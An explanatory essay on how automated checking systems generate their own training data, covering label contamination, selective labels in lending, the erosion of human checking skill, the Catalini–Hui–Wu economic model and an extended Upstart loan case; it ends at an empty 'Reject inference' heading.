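# Automated decisions that train their own successors, and what happens to human expertise

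## How automated checking produces its own training data

In automated verification, software checks whether a claim, an output or a transaction is acceptable, without a person judging each case. Lenders run such checks on loan applications, and software teams run them on new code. Each check leaves a record that machine-learning systems can learn from, so the decisions of one version of a system can become training data for the next. This loop can improve the system, but it can also hide the system's mistakes and take away the routine work through which people learned to catch them.

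### An invented example: the invoice checker

Suppose a wholesaler receives 10,000 invoices a month and employs ten clerks to check them. A clerk compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, then presses "approve" or "reject". The wholesaler stores that answer with the invoice as a *label*, a recorded answer to a case from which a model can learn. The *ground truth* is whether the wholesaler owed the money. If a tired clerk approves a duplicate bill, the label contradicts the ground truth, but the record looks the same as a correct one.

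After a year the wholesaler has 120,000 labelled invoices and trains a model on them. The model scores every new invoice, and the wholesaler lets it clear the 70 per cent with the safest scores. The remaining 3,000 a month go to the clerks with a recommendation attached; a clerk who decides against the recommendation makes an *override*. This is ordinary automation, and probably sensible. But the wholesaler files the model's clearances as "approved", in the same column as the clerks' approvals, so 84,000 of the 120,000 new labels in the second year come from the model. The next model trains on all of them and clears 90 per cent, so in the third year the clerks supply only 12,000 of the 120,000 labels.

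Suppose that early in the second year the wholesaler signs a new contract with a haulier that abolishes a fuel surcharge, but the haulier keeps billing it. The model clears these charges because the clerks had correctly approved hundreds of fuel surcharges the year before. Each cleared invoice enters the database as another example of a good invoice with a fuel surcharge. The third-year model is therefore trained on more examples of approved surcharges than its predecessor was, but none of the extra examples is evidence that the surcharge is still valid. If the wholesaler tests the model against its own records, clearing an overcharge counts as a correct decision.

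The *data loop* is the part of this circle in which a system's decisions produce the data that train or justify its next version. In the *skill loop*, reliance on the system reduces the staff's practice and skill, and their loss of skill increases reliance. By the third year the wholesaler needs only a few clerks, and a new clerk rarely sees an ordinary invoice.

*CloudScan* (Palm, Winther and Laws, 2017) describes a commercial product that reads invoices and fills in fields such as the date and the total. Users review and correct the fields before accepting the invoice, and the accepted version becomes training data. Palm and colleagues used 326,471 invoices gathered this way. They call the accepted versions "validated" but acknowledge that some still differ from the printed page, because the text recognition failed or because the user typed something else, by mistake or on purpose. The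 same versions served as the correct answers in testing, so a model that read the printed date correctly was marked wrong whenever the user had accepted a different one.

### Where the new labels come from

The wholesaler's database can receive labels from real outcomes, human corrections and the system's own unchecked decisions. An error becomes visible only when two answers to the same case differ. A real outcome or a clerk's correction can differ from the model's answer. But when the model clears a case and someone files that decision as the label, the two always match, so even thousands of these labels can't reveal an error.

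**Real outcomes** are events that happen after the decision and outside the system, such as a borrower repaying a loan or the haulier's accountant noticing the surcharge and refunding it. They are the best evidence but often arrive late. *Feedback latency* is the time between a decision and when we can know whether it was correct. For card fraud, *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working detection system, only 1 per cent of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud. A non-negligible share were still undetected after a day, with at least three more transactions already on the account. A model retrained in the meantime would have to treat those cards as unknown or, worse, as legitimate.

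A lender who refuses an applicant will not learn whether that applicant would have repaid, a gap that researchers call selective labels. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe a similar gap in hiring software, which learns about the skills of only the candidates the employer hired. Under their classification, retraining alone creates no loop of this kind if each case and its outcome enter the training data regardless of what the system decided.

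Even when an outcome is observed, the decision may have affected it. As Pagan and colleagues point out, a lender who judges a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In medicine, a prediction can instead lead to action that prevents the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure holds, and the model then appears to have overestimated the risk. The outcomes in both examples are real, but they don't show what would have happened without the prediction, which is what the model's owner wants to know.

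**Human corrections** are quicker. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a detector that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators examine those transactions, and their findings train one classifier, while a separate one handles the labels that arrive later. The investigators' labels cover only the transactions the detector flagged. Likewise, the wholesaler's clerks can override the model only on the invoices it sends them, which do not include the surcharge invoices.

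Another weakness is that people who see the machine's answer first tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority decisions overlapped with only 40 per cent of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's tags first, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented them. Scoring GPT-4 against the assisted answers raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false tags on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model had not changed. The task was deliberately subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would be less influenced. The effect may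 well be smaller for invoices, which more often have a right answer. Still, a clerk's agreement is stronger evidence if the clerk decided before seeing the recommendation.

**The system's own unchecked decisions** are the easiest training data to obtain and soon the largest source. Retraining on them can make a model worse, and the false labels can be hard to detect. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, mainly using a hospital model that predicts death within 48 hours. They assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death leads to palliative care and so becomes a recorded death, and they updated the model each year on the resulting records. The model deteriorated, but the corrupted labels could make its performance look stable or even better. They also tried several methods for finding the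 false labels. On a credit-risk dataset, none did better than chance, because the errors were systematic and so resembled the pattern the model had learned.

Adam and colleagues deliberately chose severe assumptions, and milder ones gave milder results. When only half of the model's errors, chosen at random, entered the records, the model deteriorated considerably less than one whose stricter threshold had halved the initial error rate. Overrides are therefore worth having even if they miss some errors, provided they are not all concentrated in the same kind of case.

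### When a data loop helps, and what entrenchment means

Nothing so far shows that a data loop must do harm. A model that never learns from new cases also goes wrong, because suppliers change their layouts and contract terms change. Doak, Smith and Ingram (2020), in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, found that models retrained on a careful selection of their own predictions generally did better on new data than models that were not retrained. Pagan and colleagues note that engineers who study dynamical systems often want feedback, and that a loop can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it.

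How far a loop can drift depends heavily on the supply of independent labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a formal version. Pick some statistic of the answers, for instance the share of female doctors whom an image tagger labels as nurses. Suppose that one round of training moves this statistic by at most δ away from its value in the training data, and that every round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the current model. Then the total drift, over any number of rounds, stays within

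(m + k) / m × δ.

With the wholesaler's second-year mix of 36,000 human and 84,000 machine labels, the limit is about 3.3 times the one-round error. With the third-year mix it is 10 times, and it grows without bound as the human share approaches zero. Actual drift may be far lower than these limits. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data hardly drifts, but one that always picks the most likely answer can drift fast. If two thirds of some indistinguishable pictures show nurses, it tags every new picture like them as a nurse, which raises the share of nurse labels in the next dataset.

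The theorem gives the wholesaler less assurance than it seems to, because it assumes that the human-labelled examples come from the same stream as everything else and that the right answers don't change. The clerks label twelve thousand invoices a year, but only those that were difficult for the model, so their labels don't protect the ordinary invoices. The right answer also changed, since the surcharge became wrong when a contract changed.

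Retraining can also make a model more accurate overall but more biased. Taori and Hashimoto found this in an image-classification experiment, where they retrained the classifier on the growing dataset. A firm that tracks only overall accuracy would miss the increase in bias.

Entrenchment is a separate problem, in which returning to human judgement becomes harder each year. In its first year with the model, the wholesaler could switch it off on a Friday and have ten competent clerks at work on Monday. Two years later, it would have to hire and train most of a department, and somebody would have to work out which old approvals a person had made. This happens whether the model has become more accurate, less accurate or neither. Falling overrides are also poor evidence of accuracy, because the count drops when people see fewer cases. Discarding old records adds to the problem. In the simulations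 by Adam and colleagues, frequent updates did more harm when each one discarded the oldest records, because the clean data from before deployment eventually dropped out of the training set.

### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, gave the first clear account of how automation wears down the skill needed to oversee it. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but the operator now gets less practice.

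Bainbridge argued that operators lose both physical skill and knowledge of the process when they don't use them. An experienced operator adjusts a process with few movements, and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. People also retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators and were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She added that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need intervention, might need the largest investment in training.

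The paper is a short synthesis of studies of process control and flight decks, and it did not follow any workforce over time. Some of its argument also depends on the urgency of decisions like a pilot's, whereas an invoice can wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. Her point about knowledge applies to the wholesaler better than her point about reflexes, because a clerk who has never handled a few thousand ordinary haulage bills has little sense of what an odd one looks like. The step that completes the loop, from weaker skill to heavier reliance, is more an inference from her account than a finding in it. It is a short inference, since a firm without capable checkers has little choice but to trust the software. Workers do not always accept automation, however. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched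 the process to manual at night unless management was present.

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies the argument to people who supervise AI agents. He expects their expertise to fade as they stop doing the work themselves. He writes as a practitioner and concedes that the decline was not yet visible, since most supervisors had started only months before. Economists have since named two parts of the process. In the codifier's curse, experts who check a system produce data that is later used to replace them. In the missing junior loop, the entry-level work that trained future experts disappears.

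### Four questions for any such system

The wholesaler example is simple because whoever invented it knows the facts. An outsider studying a real lender, airline or software company has to establish the facts piece by piece, mostly by asking four questions.

1. What does the system check, and who or what does the checking? The wholesaler's software checks whether an invoice resembles those that it approved before, which is some distance from checking whether the money is owed.
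2. Do the results return as training data, and if so, on whose evidence? A column marked "approved" may hold outcomes, clerks' judgements and the model's own clearances all mixed together.
3. Are any of the data independent of the system's decisions? A few hundred invoices drawn by lot and checked by clerks who cannot see the model's score would qualify.
4. What happened to human skill? Headcount gives only a rough answer. It is more telling whether the remaining staff could still do the work if the system stopped, and whether new staff have any way to learn it.

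## An economic model of the loop

Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA combine the data loop and the skill loop in one economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, sums up their concern as being that AI makes it cheap to produce work, but not to judge whether the work is any good. The paper also discusses insurance and geopolitics, but the part relevant to the wholesaler and its clerks fits into four equations, which cover the cost of doing a task by machine, the cost of checking it, the growth of human experience and the growth of the knowledge that software can use.

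### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

For a task i, the cost to automate is

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP)).

H_i is the task's "intrinsic information entropy", roughly how much someone would have to measure to get the task right. It is high for business strategy and low for matching an invoice to an order. K_C is the stock of computing power. A is public knowledge, such as published research and open models, and K_IP is private knowledge, such as a firm's records of past cases. Computing power multiplies knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves the cost, c_A. A firm automates the task once c_A falls below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

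The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) × t_fb(i) / S_nm.

S_nm is the checker's stock of experience (the subscript stands for "non-measurable"), w(S_nm) is the wage that experience earns, and t_fb is the feedback latency. Latency multiplies the cost because Catalini, Hui and Wu count the whole time that the checker is answerable for an approval. That lasts until the outcome is known, which takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture-capital investment. Experience divides the cost because an expert can often foresee an outcome that a novice would have to wait for. A firm pays for the check only if its cost, c_H, is below B, the most the firm will spend on safety.

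Suppose a duplicate bill comes to light within a month, when the supplier's statement arrives, while the abolished fuel surcharge takes a year to be noticed. By this formula, the surcharge costs twelve times as much to check, even if a clerk spends the same two minutes on each invoice. That ratio seems too high for invoices, though it may be about right for an engineer's approval of a bridge. The model makes the cost strictly proportional to the delay for convenience, not because anyone has observed this.

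More computing power lowers c_A but does not change the cost of human checking. As computing power grows, some tasks enter what Catalini and his co-authors call the safe industrial zone, where automation is cheap and human checking is affordable. Others enter the runaway risk zone, where automation is cheap but checking costs more than B. Firms still have a reason to automate these tasks, especially if others bear most of the damage from errors.

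The paper's main measure, the measurability gap, is the share of tasks that machines can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably check. The gap can mislead on its own. If both shares are 70 per cent, the gap is zero, but if only 50 per cent of tasks fall into both groups, there are still 20 per cent that machines can affordably do and people cannot affordably check. Catalini and his co-authors acknowledge this and place the danger in those tasks rather than in the gap.

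### Why a unit test counts as execution

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. The model counts this as execution because anyone can run the test and see whether it passes, though most people would call it a check. Human verification covers only the checking that nobody has yet reduced to a measurement. Its capacity is S_nm × T_nm, where S_nm is experience and T_nm is the hours that people spend on it.

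This is because the model treats measurable and non-measurable work as complements, so plenty of one makes the other more valuable. Within measurable work, however, people and AI agents compete. For example, an engineer who runs tests by hand competes with a computer that runs them for almost nothing. If the engineer instead asks whether the tests cover the right cases, that work complements the computer's. But once the engineer writes a missing case as a new test, checking that case becomes measurable work that the computer can also do.

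Automated verification therefore counts as execution in the model. At the wholesaler, comparing an invoice with the order and the delivery note was already execution when clerks did it. Noticing that a new contract had abolished the surcharge was verification, at least until somebody entered the contract terms into the database.

This makes the claim that human verification is the bottleneck partly true by definition. If economists give another name to every check a machine can perform, the remaining verification will always be work that machines can't do. The paper doesn't measure how much of that work there is or how fast it shrinks, which are empirical questions.

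### Experience and the missing junior loop

Experience grows through education and practice and fades with time:

change in S_nm = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S_nm.

T_e is time in formal education, T_m is time spent on measurable work, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, such as drills on invented cases. The fidelity σ, between 0 and 1, is the value of an hour of simulation relative to an hour of real work. γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, δ is how fast people turn the two into experience, and d is how fast experience fades. The model multiplies the education and practice terms, so someone with no practice gains no experience, however long they studied.

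When gains equal losses, experience settles at a level proportional to T_e^γ × practice^(1−γ), where practice is T_m + σ × T_sim. With γ = 0.3, practice matters more than education. If education stays fixed and software takes over four fifths of the routine work, practice falls to 0.2 of its old level and experience settles at 0.2^0.7, or about 32 per cent, of its old level. At a fixed wage, the cost to verify roughly triples.

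Now suppose the firm fills the lost time with 0.8 units of simulation at a fidelity of 0.5. Practice rises to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and experience recovers to 0.6^0.7, or about 70 per cent. Checking is still about 43 per cent more expensive than before the cut in practice. These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. In an occupation that people learn mostly from books, with γ = 0.7, the same cut in practice would leave experience at 62 per cent even without simulation.

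This model is a theoretical version of the missing junior loop. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) describes the loop to a town hall on work as four steps: firms automate entry-level work because doing so is cheap, juniors never build judgement through repetition, the supply of experts shrinks, and eventually nobody is left who can check the machines.

Experience would decline gradually towards its new resting level, at the rate d. If it fades at 10 per cent a year, it would still stand at about 73 per cent five years after the cut in practice. The firm would save on wages immediately, so it could spend several years believing it had lost very little. The plants Bainbridge described were in a similar position, because they depended on operators trained before the automation.

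The assumption of a fixed wage is important here, because Catalini and his co-authors also consider wages that rise faster than experience. If the wage grows with experience to the power 1.5, the cost to verify grows with the square root of experience, so a fall in experience to 32 per cent of its old level cuts the cost of checking to 57 per cent. They use rising wages to explain why firms can't afford the best experts, and a fixed wage to show that lost experience makes checking more expensive. Both may be true, since the first compares two checkers in today's market and the second describes a whole profession that has lost its skill, where scarcity would presumably push wages up. But the paper uses S_nm in both cases and does not work out what the wage would be after such a loss.

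### The codifier's curse

The fourth equation describes the total stock of knowledge, public and private:

change in (A + K_IP) = δ × (A + K_IP) × (T_nm + T_m) + β × T_nm.

In this equation, δ is research productivity, not the speed of learning. It belongs to the term for ordinary research, in which people build on existing knowledge. The added term, β × T_nm, is the data that firms extract from experts' checking. T_nm is the time people spend steering and checking, and β, the capture rate, measures how efficiently digital systems record that work.

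When a lawyer marks up a contract or a clerk overrides the invoice model, the record can join K_IP. A larger K_IP lowers c_A, so for more tasks, automation costs less than the wage. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the codifier's curse. It most affects the work for which firms value experts most, because an expert who resolves an unusual case and logs the answer creates training data for the next model. In an interview in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says he expects the effect to appear first in software, because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, but he also expects it in legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage.

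Experts may sell their corrections even when they would all be better off refusing. Suppose 100 experts know much the same things, and a company offers each of them £20,000 for a set of corrections. Each set it buys lowers every expert's later earnings by £1,000. An expert who sells gains £20,000 and loses only £1,000 through her own set, so she is better off selling whatever the others do. But if all 100 sell, each gains £20,000 and loses £100,000. An expert who refuses alone can do little to prevent this, particularly if the company can buy the same knowledge from somebody else.

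In the paper's version, experts keep checking as long as today's wage exceeds the present value of the future earnings they will lose because of their data. The dilemma is weaker where experts are few or can bargain as a group, as a licensed profession might. It also fits the wholesaler's clerks badly, because they never sell their data. They press "approve" or "reject" as part of the job, and the employer keeps the record.

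### AI as the checker

When human checking becomes too expensive, a firm can have another AI system do it. Murray reports that the three researchers call this a "tempting shortcut". In the model, the firm then pays the lower of the human cost and ξ / K_C, where ξ is the computation a check requires. As computing power K_C grows, the cost of an AI check falls towards zero and almost everything looks affordable to check.

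Catalini and his co-authors use a number τ between 0 and 1, which they call alignment, to describe how well a system's behaviour matches human intentions. In their model, alignment decays in proportion to the measurability gap multiplied by a sensitivity η, unless people work to maintain it. If AI does the checking, they multiply η by a correlation penalty, κ_corr, which they take to be much larger than 1.

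The penalty represents the blind spots that a model and its checker share. Suppose a model misjudges 10 per cent of invoices. A checker that misses one in ten of those errors lets through errors on 1 per cent of all invoices. A checker trained on similar data might miss six in ten, because it tends to accept the same wrong answers, and so let through errors on 6 per cent. That is still better than having no checker, but it causes harm if the firm believes the rate is 1 per cent and sends far more work through the system as a result. The paper assumes a large κ_corr, but how often the errors of real AI systems coincide has to be measured.

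Catalini and his co-authors use the same symbol for two gaps: the measured gap, which shrinks when AI checking is cheap, and the gap as it would be with human checkers only. The decay of alignment is the product of η, κ_corr and the gap. If the measured gap is used and it shrinks to zero, the decay does too, however large the penalty. The model therefore produces the false confidence they warn of only if the decay is calculated from the human-only gap.

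### Untested assumptions

Catalini, Hui and Wu do not estimate any of these parameters. Their figures plot illustrative values, and the empirical findings they cite come from other researchers. One of those findings is a fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, which is evidence about jobs and not directly about skill. The core model also assumes, rather than derives, that automation reduces the amount of routine work people do. The assumption is reasonable, but the missing junior loop follows almost directly from it.

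The version of the model that the paper solves never runs the two halves of the loop together. To keep the mathematics manageable, it fixes the path of automation's power in advance and leaves the data from experts' checking to a remark. So the prediction that the codifier's curse and the missing junior loop speed each other up is a verbal argument supported by separate equations. In June, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) still described the paper as a working paper, and a full formal treatment of the extensions is promised in an update.

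Two simplifications matter most for the loop. First, the term β × T_nm counts only hours of checking, so a clerk's thousandth approval of an ordinary invoice adds as much to the stock of knowledge as the discovery of the abolished surcharge, even though in the paper's account the value comes from rare corrections. Second, the term leaves out the checker's experience, so a novice's hour adds as much as an expert's. In practice, labels from people who rely on the machine's answer may contain little that the machine lacked, as the experiment with crowdworkers by Schroeder and colleagues suggests. If so, the curse would weaken as checkers lost their skill, because the next model would learn less from their corrections. That might slow automation or fill the training data with errors, and the equation includes neither effect.

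The other simplification is that checking teaches the checker nothing. T_nm is absent from the equation for experience, so a clerk who spends ten years judging difficult invoices learns from none of them. That can't be right in general. If an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of doing, 0.8 units of checking would restore experience to the same 70 per cent as in the simulation. Wu recommends "supervised verification apprenticeships", which presumably assume that people can learn by checking. But Bainbridge's operators lost skill over years of watching automatic systems. The difference is plausibly whether the checker has to make a judgement and then finds out if it was correct.

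The equation also omits feedback latency, so in the model, practice teaches as much when the answer comes ten years later as when it comes the same afternoon.

### Rival models

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) are more optimistic about human judgement. In their model, as Catalini, Hui and Wu describe it, AI replaces the effort and skill of carrying out an idea, while people supply the judgement to see what could be improved. A machine must rely on judgement that people specified beforehand, so it has a lasting disadvantage, the "flexibility gap". In the model, better tools make flexible judgement more valuable and full automation less likely.

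The disagreement arises because Agrawal and his co-authors hold that gap fixed, while Catalini and his co-authors let it shrink as firms record more expert decisions. In the Farsight interview Catalini dismisses appeals to taste and judgement as "mostly cope", although he exempts frontier research, politics and deciding what is worth doing. Recorded judgement replaces experts faster where the same surprises recur. The surcharge shows why the question is hard to settle, because the wholesaler can add the missing contract terms to its data, but the next costly surprise may have nothing to do with contracts.

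Other economists focus on how juniors become experts. Garicano and Rayo (2025), as summarised by Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, study the bargain between a master and a novice. AI raises what a novice can earn without training, which makes apprenticeship less attractive, but it also raises what an expert can produce, which makes training more worthwhile. The apprenticeship survives if the joint gain covers the cost of taking the novice on. Novices can pay for their training by accepting a low wage, and the bargain affects nobody else, so the loss of an apprenticeship is not in itself a market failure. Catalini and his co-authors leave out this bargain, and in their model practice disappears along with the routine work. Ide (2025) keeps the bargain but adds a minimum on novices' pay and a limit on what they can borrow. Some novices then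 can't afford training that would be worth its cost, and firms automate more than is good for society.

Afrouzi and colleagues model the whole economy rather than a bargain between two people. People start as workers, learn at a rate that depends on how many tasks workers still perform, and become managers once they have learned enough. Firms can use the same technology to replace workers on existing tasks or to help managers create and maintain new ones. Because workers take their skills with them when they change jobs, firms don't consider how their automation affects the supply of future managers, and no individual worker can accept a pay cut large enough to change a firm's decision.

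If people can learn a great deal on the job, the economy's long-run equilibria, where they exist, come in pairs. In the high-learning equilibrium, firms automate little, workers' wages are low and people learn fast. Cheaper technology helps because skilled managers use it to create more tasks for juniors to learn from. In the low-learning equilibrium, firms automate heavily and workers' wages are higher, but cheaper technology pushes learning towards zero, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. Profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to notice which one they are in, but people entering the workforce are worse off over their lifetimes in the trap. Where the capacity to learn is low, there is only one equilibrium and the trap does not arise.

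The more hopeful outcome comes from the supply of new tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu work with a fixed range of tasks, so automation can only reduce real practice, and simulation has to replace it. The model by Afrouzi and colleagues has no equivalent of the codifier's curse, because its managers do not produce training data as they work. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) also find more than one resting point, including one in which human learning shuts down. As Afrouzi and colleagues describe that model, the damage occurs through general knowledge, a public good, rather than through wages and careers, and the remedy adjusts the AI's accuracy.

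The remedy also depends on the choice of assumptions. Catalini and his co-authors want firms to be liable for unchecked work, which would raise the budget B, and they want investment in simulated practice and in tools that reveal errors sooner. Afrouzi and colleagues propose a tax on the profits from automating existing tasks and a subsidy, at the same rate, for spending on creating and maintaining new ones. The rate would be highest when the economy is closest to the trap. They warn against a general tax on AI because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create the work that juniors learn from.

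## Consumer loans: learning only from the loans that were made

Upstart, an American company founded in 2012, runs an online marketplace for loans. More than 100 banks and credit unions use its machine-learning models to assess applicants. Its training data are better than the invoice checker's in one respect, because its main labels record real outcomes, namely whether borrowers paid their instalments, whatever the model predicted. But Upstart has no repayment record from applicants who don't get a loan.

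### From application to retraining

Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2024, the annual report that US-listed companies must file, describes how the company handles an applicant's request for an interest rate. Upstart first applies the lender's own fixed rules, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum ratio of debt to income. Most refusals happen at this point, before the underwriting model receives any information. For the remaining applicants, the model estimates the risk of default from more than 2,500 variables covering credit history, employment, education, bank transactions and how the person filled in the application. A pricing model then combines that estimate with the return the lender wants and the highest interest rate it allows.

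Other models estimate the risk that an applicant has misstated their income or identity, or is taking out several loans at once. If the software can't verify the applicant's information, credit analysts and fraud specialists take over, using tools that prescribe a series of steps for each applicant.

Once the loan is funded, the borrower repays it monthly, most often over three or five years. Upstart learns from the loan before it ends. One of its models predicts the likelihood of default for each period of the term, so a four-month-old loan can supply four months of evidence. To predict defaults in month 40, the model has to rely on loans made years earlier, perhaps in a different economy.

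The company presents this loop as its main advantage. "We generate our own training data," Upstart (2025) told investors. Upstart's *Fair lending* page describes a "virtuous cycle", in which people whom a traditional lender would have declined take out loans, and their repayments lead the model to approve more applicants like them. Investors, rather than banks, often fund the first of those loans. Upstart reports that institutional investors bought 64 per cent of its lending by value in 2025, including higher-risk loans that banks may find uneconomic to hold. Their money in effect pays for repayment data on borrowers whom a bank would have avoided, and Upstart acknowledges that this funding lets it develop its models faster than bank funding alone would.

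### What the two headline figures count

Upstart (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the loans originated on its platform in 2025 were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". For personal loans, the figure covers every step from the first rate request to paying out the money. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, it covers only the steps up to approval, because some jurisdictions require a person to act after that.

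Work by staff at banks and car dealers therefore does not count as human involvement. The figure also excludes applicants who got no loan. Suppose software handles 1,000 applications alone and 900 become loans, while analysts handle another 300 and 100 become loans. Then 90 per cent of the loans are fully automated, although analysts worked on 23 per cent of the applications. Upstart's figures for different years are not all comparable, because the 75 per cent it reported for 2022 counted instant approvals with no document upload or phone call.

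The second figure is the number of repayment events. Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2022 gives a successful repayment and a delinquency as examples of an event, and compares events to the rows of a spreadsheet. The company had 44.4 million events at the end of 2022 and nearly 82 million two years later, and passed 100 million in the last quarter of 2025. A borrower who pays off a three-year loan monthly produces 36 events, so 100 million events would equal about 2.8 million such loans. The model also learns less from 36 payments by one person than from one payment each by 36 people.

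Collecting more repayment events does not add outcomes for people who did not borrow. Upstart made 1,497,149 loans in 2025, or 19.4 per cent of the rate inquiries that it judged legitimate. The other inquiries, about 6.2 million, did not lead to a loan. Some of the people who made them were refused, others turned down an offer, and some may have inquired more than once.

### The applicants without an outcome

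Selective labels can hide a large error about the people a lender refuses. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and a model approves 600 and rejects 400. It predicts that 20 per cent of the rejected applicants would default, but only 8 per cent would. Perhaps these applicants are agency nurses, who change employers often but rarely lack work, and the model has learned from other borrowers to associate frequent job changes with default. If the lender had accepted all 400, about 368 would have repaid and 32 would have defaulted, rather than the predicted 80.

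The lender never sees any of this, because it has no repayments from the 400. The next model trains on the 600 approved loans, and it can predict those very well while remaining wrong about the nurses. Testing the model on loans held back from training doesn't reveal the error, since those also come from the 600. After ten rounds the lender has 6,000 outcomes for the people it approves and still none for the people it rejects. This error need not grow, unlike the one with the fuel surcharge, where each round of training added more false approvals.

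To discover the error, the lender would have to lend to some of the people it would normally reject. Among 20 chosen at random, it should expect between one and two defaults if the true rate is 8 per cent, and four if it is 20 per cent. But the probability of two or three defaults is about 41 per cent at the lower rate and 34 per cent at the higher one, so that result would hardly help the lender tell which rate is correct. With 200 loans, it should expect about 16 defaults at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one. About 95 per cent of the time, the count would fall between 9 and 24 at the lower rate and between 29 and 51 at the higher one, and those ranges don't overlap.

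If the model turned out to be right, 40 of the 200 loans would default, at a cost of $140,000. This assumes loans of $7,000 each, roughly Upstart's average in late 2025, and a loss of half the money on each default. A platform that makes 1.5 million loans a year could easily afford that. But it doesn't know in advance which applicants it misjudges, and testing 500 groups this way would take 100,000 loans. Random approval is still useful well beyond lending, as a way to get evidence that doesn't depend on the system's decisions.

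At Upstart, the lenders' fixed rules cause most of the refusals, so the model's own errors have less effect on which loan outcomes are missing from its data. The rules also differ between lenders, so someone who falls below one bank's minimum score may get a loan from another, which gives the model some outcomes for people like that. Upstart has also gone back to earlier visitors and approved some of them once its models improved. The model still has no outcomes for people whom every lender's rules exclude. If a bank relaxed its rules because it trusted the model, the model would have to judge applicants unlike any it had learned from.

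### The loans of 2021 and 2022

When a model is too optimistic about the people it approves, the error does show up, though it may take a while. In March 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares. Bonds backed by the company's 2021 loans seemed to be deteriorating faster than those backed by its 2018 to 2020 loans. The analyst added that the underwriting model had "yet to be battle-tested", because the company had never operated through a true recession.

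In its annual filing for 2022, Upstart acknowledged that the loans institutional investors had bought from 2021 to mid-2022 had underperformed their target returns. These investors were earning less than the models had led them to expect, but Upstart still expected a positive return on every quarterly group of loans since 2018 for a buyer who had invested equally in all of the loans. It also expected the loans that banks had kept to meet or exceed their targets.

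The problem lasted longer than that filing suggested. Two years later, Upstart forecast that its core personal loans would miss their targets for 13 quarters in a row, from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2024. Its training data grew throughout the later part of that period, but more repayment data did not quickly correct the forecasts. The company attributes the later recovery to several factors, including more conservative underwriting and a steadier economy.

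The economy probably explains much of the shortfall. In 2023 the company introduced the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how economic conditions affect repayment of its personal loans. Paul Gu, Upstart's co-founder and incoming chief executive, said on the *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that the index averaged around 0.8 in 2021 and was above 1.4 for most of 2025. By his account, an identical loan was 43 per cent less likely to default in 2021. Pandemic stimulus money was supporting many households then, so repayments from that time would have made borrowers look safer than they later proved.

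If so, the main fault was a change in the ground truth, like the one when the wholesaler signed its new contract, rather than selective labels. But the index is Upstart's own estimate, so it isn't independent evidence of how much of the shortfall came from the economy and how much from the model. The difference between the investors' loans and the banks' loans fits either explanation, because a downturn tends to hurt riskier borrowers most, and a new kind of lender also has the least data about them.

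Even the recovery is hard to date, because it takes time to see how loans perform. In its filing for 2024, Upstart expected loans from the second quarter of that year onwards to perform in line with their targets. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), which covers the period to June 2026, it expected personal loans from the fourth quarter of 2024 to underperform, along with those made between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. The later list omits 2021 and 2022, possibly because it covers only the latest 12 quarters. Shareholders have also sued Upstart over statements about its business and prospects. Upstart denies the claims, and the case was still pending at the time of the later filing.

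Investors noticed the errors in the 2021 loans because they received less money than they had expected. But when a lender wrongly refuses a nurse who would have repaid, its accounts show no loss. Lenders naturally respond to bad loans by tightening their underwriting, which also increases the number of applicants whose outcomes nobody records. A lender that corrects only the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become too strict, unless something else leads it to approve more applicants. Something evidently did at Upstart, where the share of inquiries that became loans rose from 15.1 per cent in 2024 to 19.4 per cent in 2025.

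### Reject inference

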